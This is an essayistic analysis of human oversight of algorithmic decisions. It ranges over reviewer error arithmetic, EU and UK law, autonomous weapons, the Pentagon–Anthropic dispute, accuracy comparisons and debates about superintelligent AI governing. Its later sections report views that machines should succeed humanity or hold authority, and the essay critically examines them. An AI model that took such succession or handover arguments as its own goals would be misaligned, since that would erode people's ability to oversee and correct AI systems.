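Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this example meets the condition, even though everyone may have acted in good faith.

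Neither condition requires a person to be close to the decision. A designer or legislator can control a system through choices she made months earlier. Control also does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is culpable because she has meaningful control of it.

The account is least definite about whose reasons count. Robodebt responded very well to the Australian government's wish to recover money, but very badly to the law and to the lives of people with irregular work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant, so their test can't settle a political dispute. But an institution that applies it must state which reasons its system should respond to.

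*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies both conditions to ration shops in India that checked customers against Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, before handing over subsidised food. It concludes that the system did not respond to the constitutional commitment to food, and that no identifiable person bore effective responsibility when a shop turned somebody away. A shopkeeper was presumably present each time, so having a human there did not help.

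### A reviewer with ten seconds per case

Suppose the caseworker has to approve 1,000 decisions at ten seconds each. She sees a name, a result and two buttons. She has no time to open a claimant's letter, so the outcome would be the same whatever the letter said. The program may respond to some of the right reasons because its designers built them in, but the caseworker adds nothing to tracking.

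She probably doesn't satisfy tracing either. She may feel responsible, but nobody has told her where the program tends to go wrong. The manager who set her quota might satisfy it, if he knows that ten seconds is too short and that claimants could rightly blame him. In that case, by this test, he should answer for the mistakes, even though her name is on the approvals.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a more practical checklist: an overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The caseworker has the power, because her buttons control the program. She lacks the knowledge, and after an hour of similar screens her attention may lapse. Her intention could weaken too, because, as Sterz and colleagues point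 out, people may avoid overruling a system if they have to file a report each time.

The time a reviewer needs depends on what she has to find out. Ten seconds can be enough to see that a passport photograph shows the wrong person or that a payment has two extra zeros.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose the program gets 5% of the 1,000 decisions wrong, so 50 are wrong and 950 are right. Each decision is either to pay or to refuse, so overturning a wrong one corrects it. If the reviewer catches a share c of the errors and wrongly overturns a share w of the correct decisions, there are 50(1 − c) + 950w errors after the review. The review therefore reduces the number of errors only if c is more than 19 times w.

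| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors missed | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approves everything** | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| **Careful** | 60% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| **Too ready to interfere** | 60% | 4% | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| **Hurried** | 20% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 59 |

Two of the four reviewers do worse than the one who approves everything. The reviewer who intervenes too readily catches as many errors as the careful one, but also overturns 4% of the correct decisions, which are so numerous that the harm outweighs the benefit.

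Human review reduces errors when more than half of the decisions it overturns were wrong. For example, a careful reviewer who overturns 49 decisions, 30 of them rightly, leaves 11 fewer errors. An office can therefore test its reviewers by asking an independent expert to re-examine a sample of the cases they overturned.

Human review becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as machines improve. If a program were wrong in only 1% of cases, review would reduce errors only if the share of wrong decisions the reviewer corrected were more than 99 times the share of correct decisions she overturned. In 1,000 cases, a reviewer who corrected 60% of the wrong decisions and overturned 2% of the correct ones would remove six of the program's ten errors but add about 20, more than doubling the total. If she ignored the program and decided every case herself with 90% accuracy, she would make 100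 errors, however good the program was. A reviewer less accurate than the program can reduce errors only if she can tell which of its decisions to leave alone.

The reviewer can do better with fewer cases. Suppose the program flags 100 decisions as doubtful, including 25 of its 50 errors. Even a reviewer who is too ready to interfere would now fix 15 errors and add three, reducing the total to 38. In the same three hours, she would have 100 seconds for each case. Sterz and colleagues describe a related method in which the program produces a set of possible answers, and a person decides only if the set contains more than one. The weakness of such methods is that nobody reviews the errors the program makes with high confidence.

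The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Wrongly refusing someone money for rent is usually much worse than overpaying someone by a few pounds, so an office might reasonably review only refusals even if this produced slightly more errors overall.

It also leaves out everything a reviewer does besides correcting errors. She can hear facts that are not in the file, explain the decision to the claimant, and tell her managers that a rule is working badly. These tasks may justify review even when it doesn't improve accuracy, but a reviewer with ten seconds per case doesn't have time for any of them.

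### Green's case against oversight rules

Governments often permit the use of algorithms on condition that a human oversees them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of these policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, and that most of the evidence suggests people can't.

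Some of his evidence comes from practice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favored release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Automation bias persists even after training.

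Green also argues that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to consult it, and if it may change one, the court should have examined whether it was good enough. Another of his examples is Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it.

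Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to show in writing that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that people have been able to oversee it in tests. He suggests testing lay volunteers first and then the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had to approve surveillance technology since 2018. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the algorithms became.

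Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught machines' errors in some settings, and that designers can improve the conditions for oversight. Green himself cites a study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. But these successes are a reason to accept Green's demand that agencies prove their oversight works, because an agency whose staff can catch errors should be able to show that they do.

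A better objection is that Green doesn't ask the existing human process to pass the same test. He wants people to keep making the decisions when the evidence is unclear. If caseworkers are wrong in 15% of cases, and a program with weak oversight would be wrong in 6%, claimants suffer while the agency gathers evidence. It would be fairer to make the agency publish error rates for both the caseworkers and the program.

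Green also uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so most of his evidence doesn't count against supervisors who study results over months. His own remedy, a form of control over the loop, can also fail because elected politicians may want a harmful system, as Australia's ministers did with Robodebt.

### The law on automated decisions

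Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

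The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could pay somebody to click on every decision. Green quotes guidance from European regulators that requires human oversight to be more than "a token gesture".

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might get no explanation, since the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would deny having decided anything. The ruling makes it harder for a lender and a scoring company to avoid responsibility by pointing to each other, but courts still have to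 work out how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply.

Britain has moved the other way with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the version of Article 22 it kept after leaving the EU. Organisations can now make significant decisions solely by machine on most lawful grounds, with tighter limits mainly for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The act also counts a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so a token reviewer should not exempt an organisation from these duties. But people have to object after the decision, and Green notes that many will have neither the knowledge nor the means to do so.

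The EU's AI Act goes further in describing what overseers need. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which according to the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. Developers must design these systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

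These rules match much of Sterz and colleagues' checklist, but they don't set a minimum time for reviewing each case or a minimum number of errors a reviewer must catch. Making reviewers aware of automation bias will not eliminate it.

Article 14's requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed even if the standards are late. It also notes that systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly, with a separate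 rule for public authorities. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline.

### Autonomous weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. One reason campaigners want to ban these weapons is Sparrow's objection that nobody could be held responsible for their killings.

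Some critics would require an operator to approve each attack shortly before it happens. Others think it is enough for a commander to follow existing military procedures when she decides where and when to use the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander can exercise control in advance, but doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. A commander would need to know how the weapon responds to civilians, whether the enemy could tamper with it and whether her staff could switch it off in time. She might know this about a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles in open sea. She would have much more difficulty with a drone that searches a city for enemy fighters, because it would have to tell them from civilians in situations nobody had foreseen.

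A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The flexible standard makes sense for missile defence, where a ship could be sunk while waiting for approval, but it also leaves the Pentagon to judge what is appropriate for its own weapons.

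Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, mainly under a convention on conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. A group of experts received a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. In November 2025, a General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging the group to finish this work with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia were among those opposed. Such resolutions aren't binding, and no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, though the ordinary laws of war still apply to these weapons.

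### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that this would not include fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of defence work.

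Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person, though it accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. This objection was largely about capability, so better models could remove it. Its objection to mass surveillance was different, because a more capable model would make surveillance more intrusive.

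The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either of these things, that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, and that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces operate. The last point is serious, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But a supplier that refuses to sell for a particular use is not setting military policy, because the government can still buy from somebody else. Punishing the supplier also goes further than declining to buy from it.

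The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood. That ruling concerns the government's power to treat a supplier as a risk and does not settle how much human control an autonomous weapon needs.

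## Whether the more accurate decider should decide

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons would weaken if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Many objections to machines that drive, diagnose or assess defendants would weaken in the same way. Once a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, anyone who still wants a person to decide has to justify the extra mistakes.

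### The argument from accuracy

The argument for handing such decisions over runs roughly like this:

1. Mistakes in some decisions kill or injure people, or cost them their liberty.
2. For some of these decisions, a machine makes fewer or less harmful mistakes than the people available to decide.
3. So insisting on a human decider in those cases harms people who would otherwise be safe or free.
4. Nobody should impose such harm without a reason that outweighs it, and the mere fact that a person decided is not such a reason.
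5. So the machine should make these decisions.

The first two steps are factual, and most of the moral disagreement is about the fourth. The fourth step is hard to reject, because a pedestrian hit by a drowsy driver gains nothing from the driver being human. Having the machine only advise a human does not always solve the problem, since human review can add errors.

The argument applies to single decisions, such as whether to brake or whom to release, where somebody can say what a mistake would be. It doesn't support letting a machine govern, because governing includes choosing what counts as a mistake.

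### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. In the clinical method, an expert studies the facts and forms an opinion. In the statistical or mechanical method, a formula combines the facts in the same way every time. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and found hardly any in which the experts did better.

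*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, called the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the clinical one. That is a fair summary, but in about half of the 136 studies neither method had much of an advantage.

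Formulas do well largely because they are consistent, whereas an expert may weigh the same file differently from one day to the next. But formulas can't account for facts that nobody built into them. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts very well whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but it doesn't take into account that he has just broken his leg. Somebody who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. But experts tend to see exceptions more often than they occur.

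In most of these studies, the formula used facts that people had collected, a task people are often good at. The studies support letting a formula combine the facts, but they don't show that it should decide what to do about the answer.

### Predicting who will return to court

A judge deciding on bail has to predict what a defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a program on New York City cases to predict who would fail to return to court, using the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. In one simulation, releasing people according to the program's ranking reduced failures to return by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to return.

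Those figures are harder to establish than they look, because when the program would release a defendant whom the judge jailed, nobody knows what he would have done if released. The judge may also have had a good reason that is missing from the file, such as a threat the defendant made in court.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, the two groups of defendants are alike. The researcher knows how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release. She has the program pick the ten riskiest of them to detain, then compares failures among the remaining 80 with failures among the strict judge's 80. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the program chose whom to detain better than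 the strict judges did.

This comparison tests whether the program could sensibly jail someone whom a lenient judge released, but not whether it could safely release someone whom even lenient judges jailed. No court ran the experiment on real defendants, so the simulation had to assume that people in the second group would behave much like similar people whom judges had released. The evidence that the program ranks risk better than judges do is still strong, but the size of the benefit is less certain.

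### Waymo's cars

Driverless cars provide evidence from actual use. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77, or 841 fewer in total). It also reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

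Waymo produced these figures itself, but from crash reports it must file with the federal government, and anyone can download the data. It raised the human crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, an institute funded by American car insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers decided themselves which crashes were serious enough to count, but had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which companies don't have to disclose. The institute's president said current data collection was inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

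Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk or exhausted. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether more of these cars would make its streets safer. But it doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo acknowledges that it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

The figures for human drivers also leave out freeways, so the 82% is not evidence about freeway driving. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026, and that another tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic the next day. California called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere.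 Nobody was hurt in the construction zones, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays several doctors who discuss a case. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83.2% correctly, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. On 325 emergency cases the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026).

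*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) explains how the test worked in an earlier version of the study. The doctor or the system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model answers from the case file and makes up a plausible result for any test the file doesn't include. The simulation was quite careful. Physicians reviewed 508 of the model's answers, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and judged that none gave away the diagnosis.

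A clinic is still very different. The journal publishes cases because they are hard and instructive, and every patient in them is seriously ill. As Nori and colleagues acknowledge, they therefore could not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people. In general practice, where most coughs have no serious cause, a system that looked for rare illnesses could send many people for frightening and unnecessary tests. Real patients may also forget a symptom or conceal how much they drink, whereas the simulated ones answered in clear clinical language.

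The emergency cases are more ordinary, but Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* points out that they came only from patients the hospital had admitted. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the records, they corrected the official diagnosis in 13, so the official diagnoses used to score the other cases probably include mistakes too. The study also didn't measure whether patients got better.

The doctors worked alone, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Even so, a lead of 47 percentage points is good evidence that the system could help a generalist with a puzzling patient, though much weaker evidence that it should replace her. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients use the system alongside standard treatment, so that researchers can compare its recommendations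 with doctors' decisions.

### Agreeing on what counts as a mistake

One objection to the argument from accuracy is that a decider can be accurate only relative to a goal. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 20% chance of not returning to court. Detaining all of them would prevent about 20 missed appearances and jail about 80 people who would have returned. No prediction, however good, can settle whether preventing those missed appearances justifies jailing those people. The data may also measure the wrong thing, as when a program predicts arrests instead of crimes and so partly predicts where the police will patrol.

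But a judge has to make the same trade-off, and she may never say how she made it. A legislature could set the trade-off openly and let a program apply it. The choice of goal also matters less if the program does better on several goals at once, as in the simulation where it jailed fewer people without increasing failures to return. Kleinberg and colleagues considered whether judges might have had other aims, such as preventing violent crime or racial inequity, and found that the program could improve on those too.

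The objection is stronger when people disagree about what should count in an individual case. Members of a parole board may disagree about whether a murderer's remorse should affect how long he stays in prison, even if they agree on the risk that he will kill again. A more accurate estimate of that risk would not resolve their disagreement.

### Reasons, hearings and a right to a human decision

People may also be owed reasons for a decision and a chance to speak before it is made. A hearing often improves accuracy, because a defendant may mention something missing from his file, such as that his sister will drive him to court. A hearing can also be valuable in itself, since someone who could lose his liberty can reasonably want to answer the case against him.

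In his 2020 article "A Right to a Human Decision", the law professor Aziz Huq asked whether such interests justify a general right to a human decision. He considered four possible grounds and concluded that none supports such a right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harmful effects on others. An office can hold a hearing and put what it learns into a program, and many human officials decide from a file without meeting anyone.

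Huq proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In the statistical sense, a program is well calibrated if the risks it gives match what happens, so that about 20% of the people given a 20% risk go on to do what it predicted. Calibration alone would not be enough. If 15% of all defendants fail to return, a program that gives everyone a 15% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Huq meant the right to cover due process, privacy and discrimination too, which makes it much more demanding than statistical calibration.

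He is right that a general right to a human decider would be too broad, since it would cover parking fines as well as prison sentences. But under his alternative, a prisoner would still need someone obliged to answer him. An official can explain why the parole board uses a program and how often it is wrong, but she may be unable to explain why it refused this man. Being unable to explain a particular decision is a serious defect when the decision keeps someone in prison, though it is trivial when a program brakes a car.

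### One mistake in every car

Waymo's cars share the same software, so they can also share the same faults, while human drivers' faults vary. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two recalls the company filed in November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

Shared mistakes also make second opinions less useful. Suppose doctors miss 10% of cases of some disease and a program misses 5%. If two doctors' mistakes were independent, only 1% of cases would be missed by both. But a patient who goes to another hospital with the same program will get the same answer, so 5% of cases still go undetected. The program therefore misses fewer cases than one doctor but more than two independent doctors. Real doctors share training and find the same cases hard, so two of them would miss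 more than 1%. An applicant for a job or a loan has a similar problem if every employer or bank uses the same software.

An advocate can reply that a company can correct a shared fault in all its cars at once, while nobody can retrain every human driver overnight. Waymo had finished updating its cars to handle hand signals by 6 November, before it filed the recall. But a correction can also fail across the whole fleet. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that federal investigators are examining cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, most of them after the company said it had fixed the problem. The closed-lane recall had no remedy yet.

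Waymo's average includes the faults that caused injuries on city streets, and it is still far better than the average for human drivers. It can't include a rare fault that has yet to appear, and a single bad update could affect thousands of cars at once. These risks are a reason to introduce updates gradually and to use systems from more than one company, but a weak reason to keep people driving.

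### Decisions that express respect

A decision can also express an attitude. When a parole board refuses to release a prisoner, it tells him that the community does not yet trust him. Some people think that only another person can tell him this with any authority, and that sending him a score treats him as an object to be sorted. This objection doesn't depend on the score being wrong, and it is close to Weizenbaum's fear for psychiatric patients.

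The objection hardly applies to reading a scan, because the radiologist isn't expressing an opinion of the patient. It is also limited in cases like parole, since a bored official who spends three minutes on a file doesn't show respect either. A prisoner held an extra year because the board overestimated his risk may reasonably think that a more accurate decision would have shown him more respect.

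Letting people choose their decider would sometimes avoid the conflict. It works well in medicine, where a patient who prefers a less accurate doctor mostly takes the risk herself. But a motorist who insists on driving puts others at risk, and a prisoner who could pick the more lenient decider would be choosing partly for his future neighbours, so choice works badly on the road or before a parole board.

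### Noise in human decisions

Several of these objections compare machines with people who listen more carefully and explain themselves more honestly than real deciders do. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use that word for unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. They describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, when the typical difference was 55%. In an older study that they cite, 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 imaginary cases, and all agreed on imprisonment in only three.

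The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, draws on this work to argue that criminal justice routinely fails to deliver justice. Different judges treat the same type of defendant differently, and a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. A judge can give reasons for a decision, but nobody can check that those reasons produced it. The bail study suggests that judges respond to features of a defendant that predict nothing, perhaps including his manner in court.

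This is a good answer to anyone who rejects machines as opaque or inconsistent but doesn't hold people to a similar test. It doesn't follow that machines should take over. Kahneman and his co-authors also recommend ways to reduce noise among people, such as asking several of them to judge a case independently and averaging the results. Someone treated harshly by one judge can appeal to another, whereas a consistent program will be just as harsh on appeal. Consistency doesn't help when the rule itself is bad, as Robodebt's income averaging was.

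### Four decisions compared

The argument from accuracy is therefore much stronger for some decisions than for others.

| Decision | Do people agree on the goal? | When do mistakes come to light? | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Does it judge someone as a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driving** | Largely | Usually at once | Often not | No |
| **Reading a scan** | Largely | Within days, or after years if the disease grows slowly | Often, if someone looks again in time | No |
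| **Refusing parole** | No | Rarely | Only in part | Yes |
| **Ordering a strike** | Only in part | Sometimes never | No | Often |

Driving is the best candidate for delegation. Nearly everyone wants to arrive without hitting anybody, and crashes show quickly whether a car is failing. Deaths on the road are irreversible, so delegation can't require every mistake to be reversible. It may be enough that people can withdraw the machine quickly, as California did within a week of the freeway incidents. Where the evidence is as good as Waymo's for city streets, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths and protects very little.

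The case for letting a program read scans is nearly as good. People still have to decide how many unnecessary biopsies they will accept to catch one more cancer, but they can decide that in advance for everybody. Feedback is slower because a missed tumour may not be discovered for years, so a hospital should keep checking a sample of the scans that the program passes as clear. Deciding how to treat a tumour is different, because two patients with identical scans may want different treatment.

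Refusing parole meets almost none of the conditions. People disagree about its goals, and a prisoner who stays inside can't show that he would have been safe, so wrongful refusals stay hidden, as they do with bail. A later hearing can release him but can't give back the extra time he served. A state could still use some of a program's accuracy by letting it approve low-risk prisoners for release and requiring a hearing before any refusal. Victims might object that they deserve a hearing too, and for serious crimes they would have a good case.

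The argument is weakest for a military strike, at least when the target is a person. The law of war requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, but there is no agreed standard for comparing the two. The attacker may also never learn who was in the building it hit. Without reliable feedback, nobody could know that the machine was more accurate, so the second step of the argument would have no support. A ship's automatic defence against missiles is more like driving, because the goal is clear and the crew sees at once whether it worked.

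If armies did find a trustworthy way to show that a machine recognised civilians better than officers do, ignoring its judgment would be hard to defend. They could let the machine block a strike but not order one. That would prevent some wrongful killings and keep a commander responsible for every attack, though soldiers who needed a strike might be harmed if the machine blocked it by mistake.

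## Whether a more intelligent machine should govern

An army that lets a machine block its strikes still chooses which wars to fight, but some people expect machines to become better than any government at such choices too. They usually have in mind superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work. A superintelligence that governed would decide what laws and taxes are for, which goes beyond applying the law to a prisoner or braking a car.

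### What the enthusiasts hope for

Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in 2024 that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years' progress in 5 to 10. He called this the "compressed 21st century" (quoted in manton, 2024, *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*). In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he also describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year, which would make them six times as large in a decade. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions, perhaps by "AI finance ministers and central bankers". He admits his political ideas are vague and may be "unrealistically utopian".

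Other companies have stated their aims more briefly. OpenAI's mission statement mentions "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, wanted to "solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else".

A minority of people hope that machines will succeed humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1999 book *Robot* that he considered future machines our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton, who thinks succession is inevitable, told Patel that designed intelligence is one of the great stages of the universe, along with the formation of stars and the beginning of life. He warned against feeling entitled to a good future because humans were here first. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also thinks it may be right to regard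 some AI systems as citizens instead of tools, and wrong to treat powerful ones as slaves.

Patel objected that being related to one's successors is no guarantee that they will be any good. If people knew that the next human generation would be Nazis, they would not want to hand over power to it. Sutton's point about citizens doesn't support succession either. If a machine had interests that mattered morally, it might deserve legal protection, and perhaps a vote. A citizen shares in government with others and has no right to replace them. (Votes for machines would raise a problem of their own, since a citizen who could make a billion copies of itself would win every election.)

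### Whether general intelligence is a worthwhile goal

Many researchers who want AI to be useful think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, is the wrong goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term creates a false impression of agreement. OpenAI's public definition concerns economically valuable work, but the paper cites a report that the company's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. The researchers also argue that such a vague goal encourages bad science, hides political choices behind technical language, and lets money or luck decide what researchers pursue. They say it also postpones decisions about what a tool is for and excludes the people the tool will affect.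 They recommend pursuing many specific goals and involving more people in choosing them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would help, but they doubt it would go far enough, because the word already carries so many utopian and dystopian associations. A stronger reply to their criticism is that vague ambitions sometimes work. Companies that set out to build general systems have built models that translate, write software and prove theorems, and specific goals might not have led there. The criticism is more convincing when applied to government, because a machine could surpass everyone at economically valuable work and still have no special claim to run a justice ministry.

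*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) objects to the industry's focus on competing with people, working without them and concentrating decisions in a few hands. The researchers note that Microsoft invested $1 billion through OpenAI in a single year to develop GPT-3 with a staff of about 150. That is nearly $7 million per employee, which they estimate was roughly the ratio at the Soviet state planning agency in 1975. They see intelligence as something people mostly achieve together, and would rather fund technology that helps people cooperate. Their examples include Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project, which has used software to find proposals that opposing groups of citizens both support.

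The paper called the pursuit of autonomous general systems unproductive, but those systems have since become extremely capable. Its concern about concentration seems better founded, since a handful of companies now control the strongest models. The two approaches are also less opposed than the paper suggests. Amodei's essay proposes using AI to gather citizens' opinions and find compromises, which a general model might do very well. But somebody still has to decide whether a model advises an assembly or replaces it.

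### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about a "silent consensus" in the industry that human primacy will end. The published version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, includes a note that the views are his own.

Two executives made similar points in November without naming Anthropic. The Straits Times reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for their say over what happens next. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He also called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that making it safe is the only task, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

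On 25 November, Axios published *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision* (Mills, 2026), which cited people familiar with internal discussions. They described a consensus "among some employees" at Anthropic that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. The article also mentioned an Anthropic slide from several years ago that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

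The article listed earlier remarks by Amodei. In February he commented on turning "life-critical" cases over to AI and said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary to defend democracy. In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to people. In his 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to what the systems think deserves reward. The article also reported his view that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions.

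Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reproduced. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and "a terrible idea" to turn governance over to AI. He said the article confused governing with doing tasks. He had mixed views on automating tasks, and was open to limits where automation would destroy many jobs or let AI build its own successors without meaningful supervision. He also accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products".

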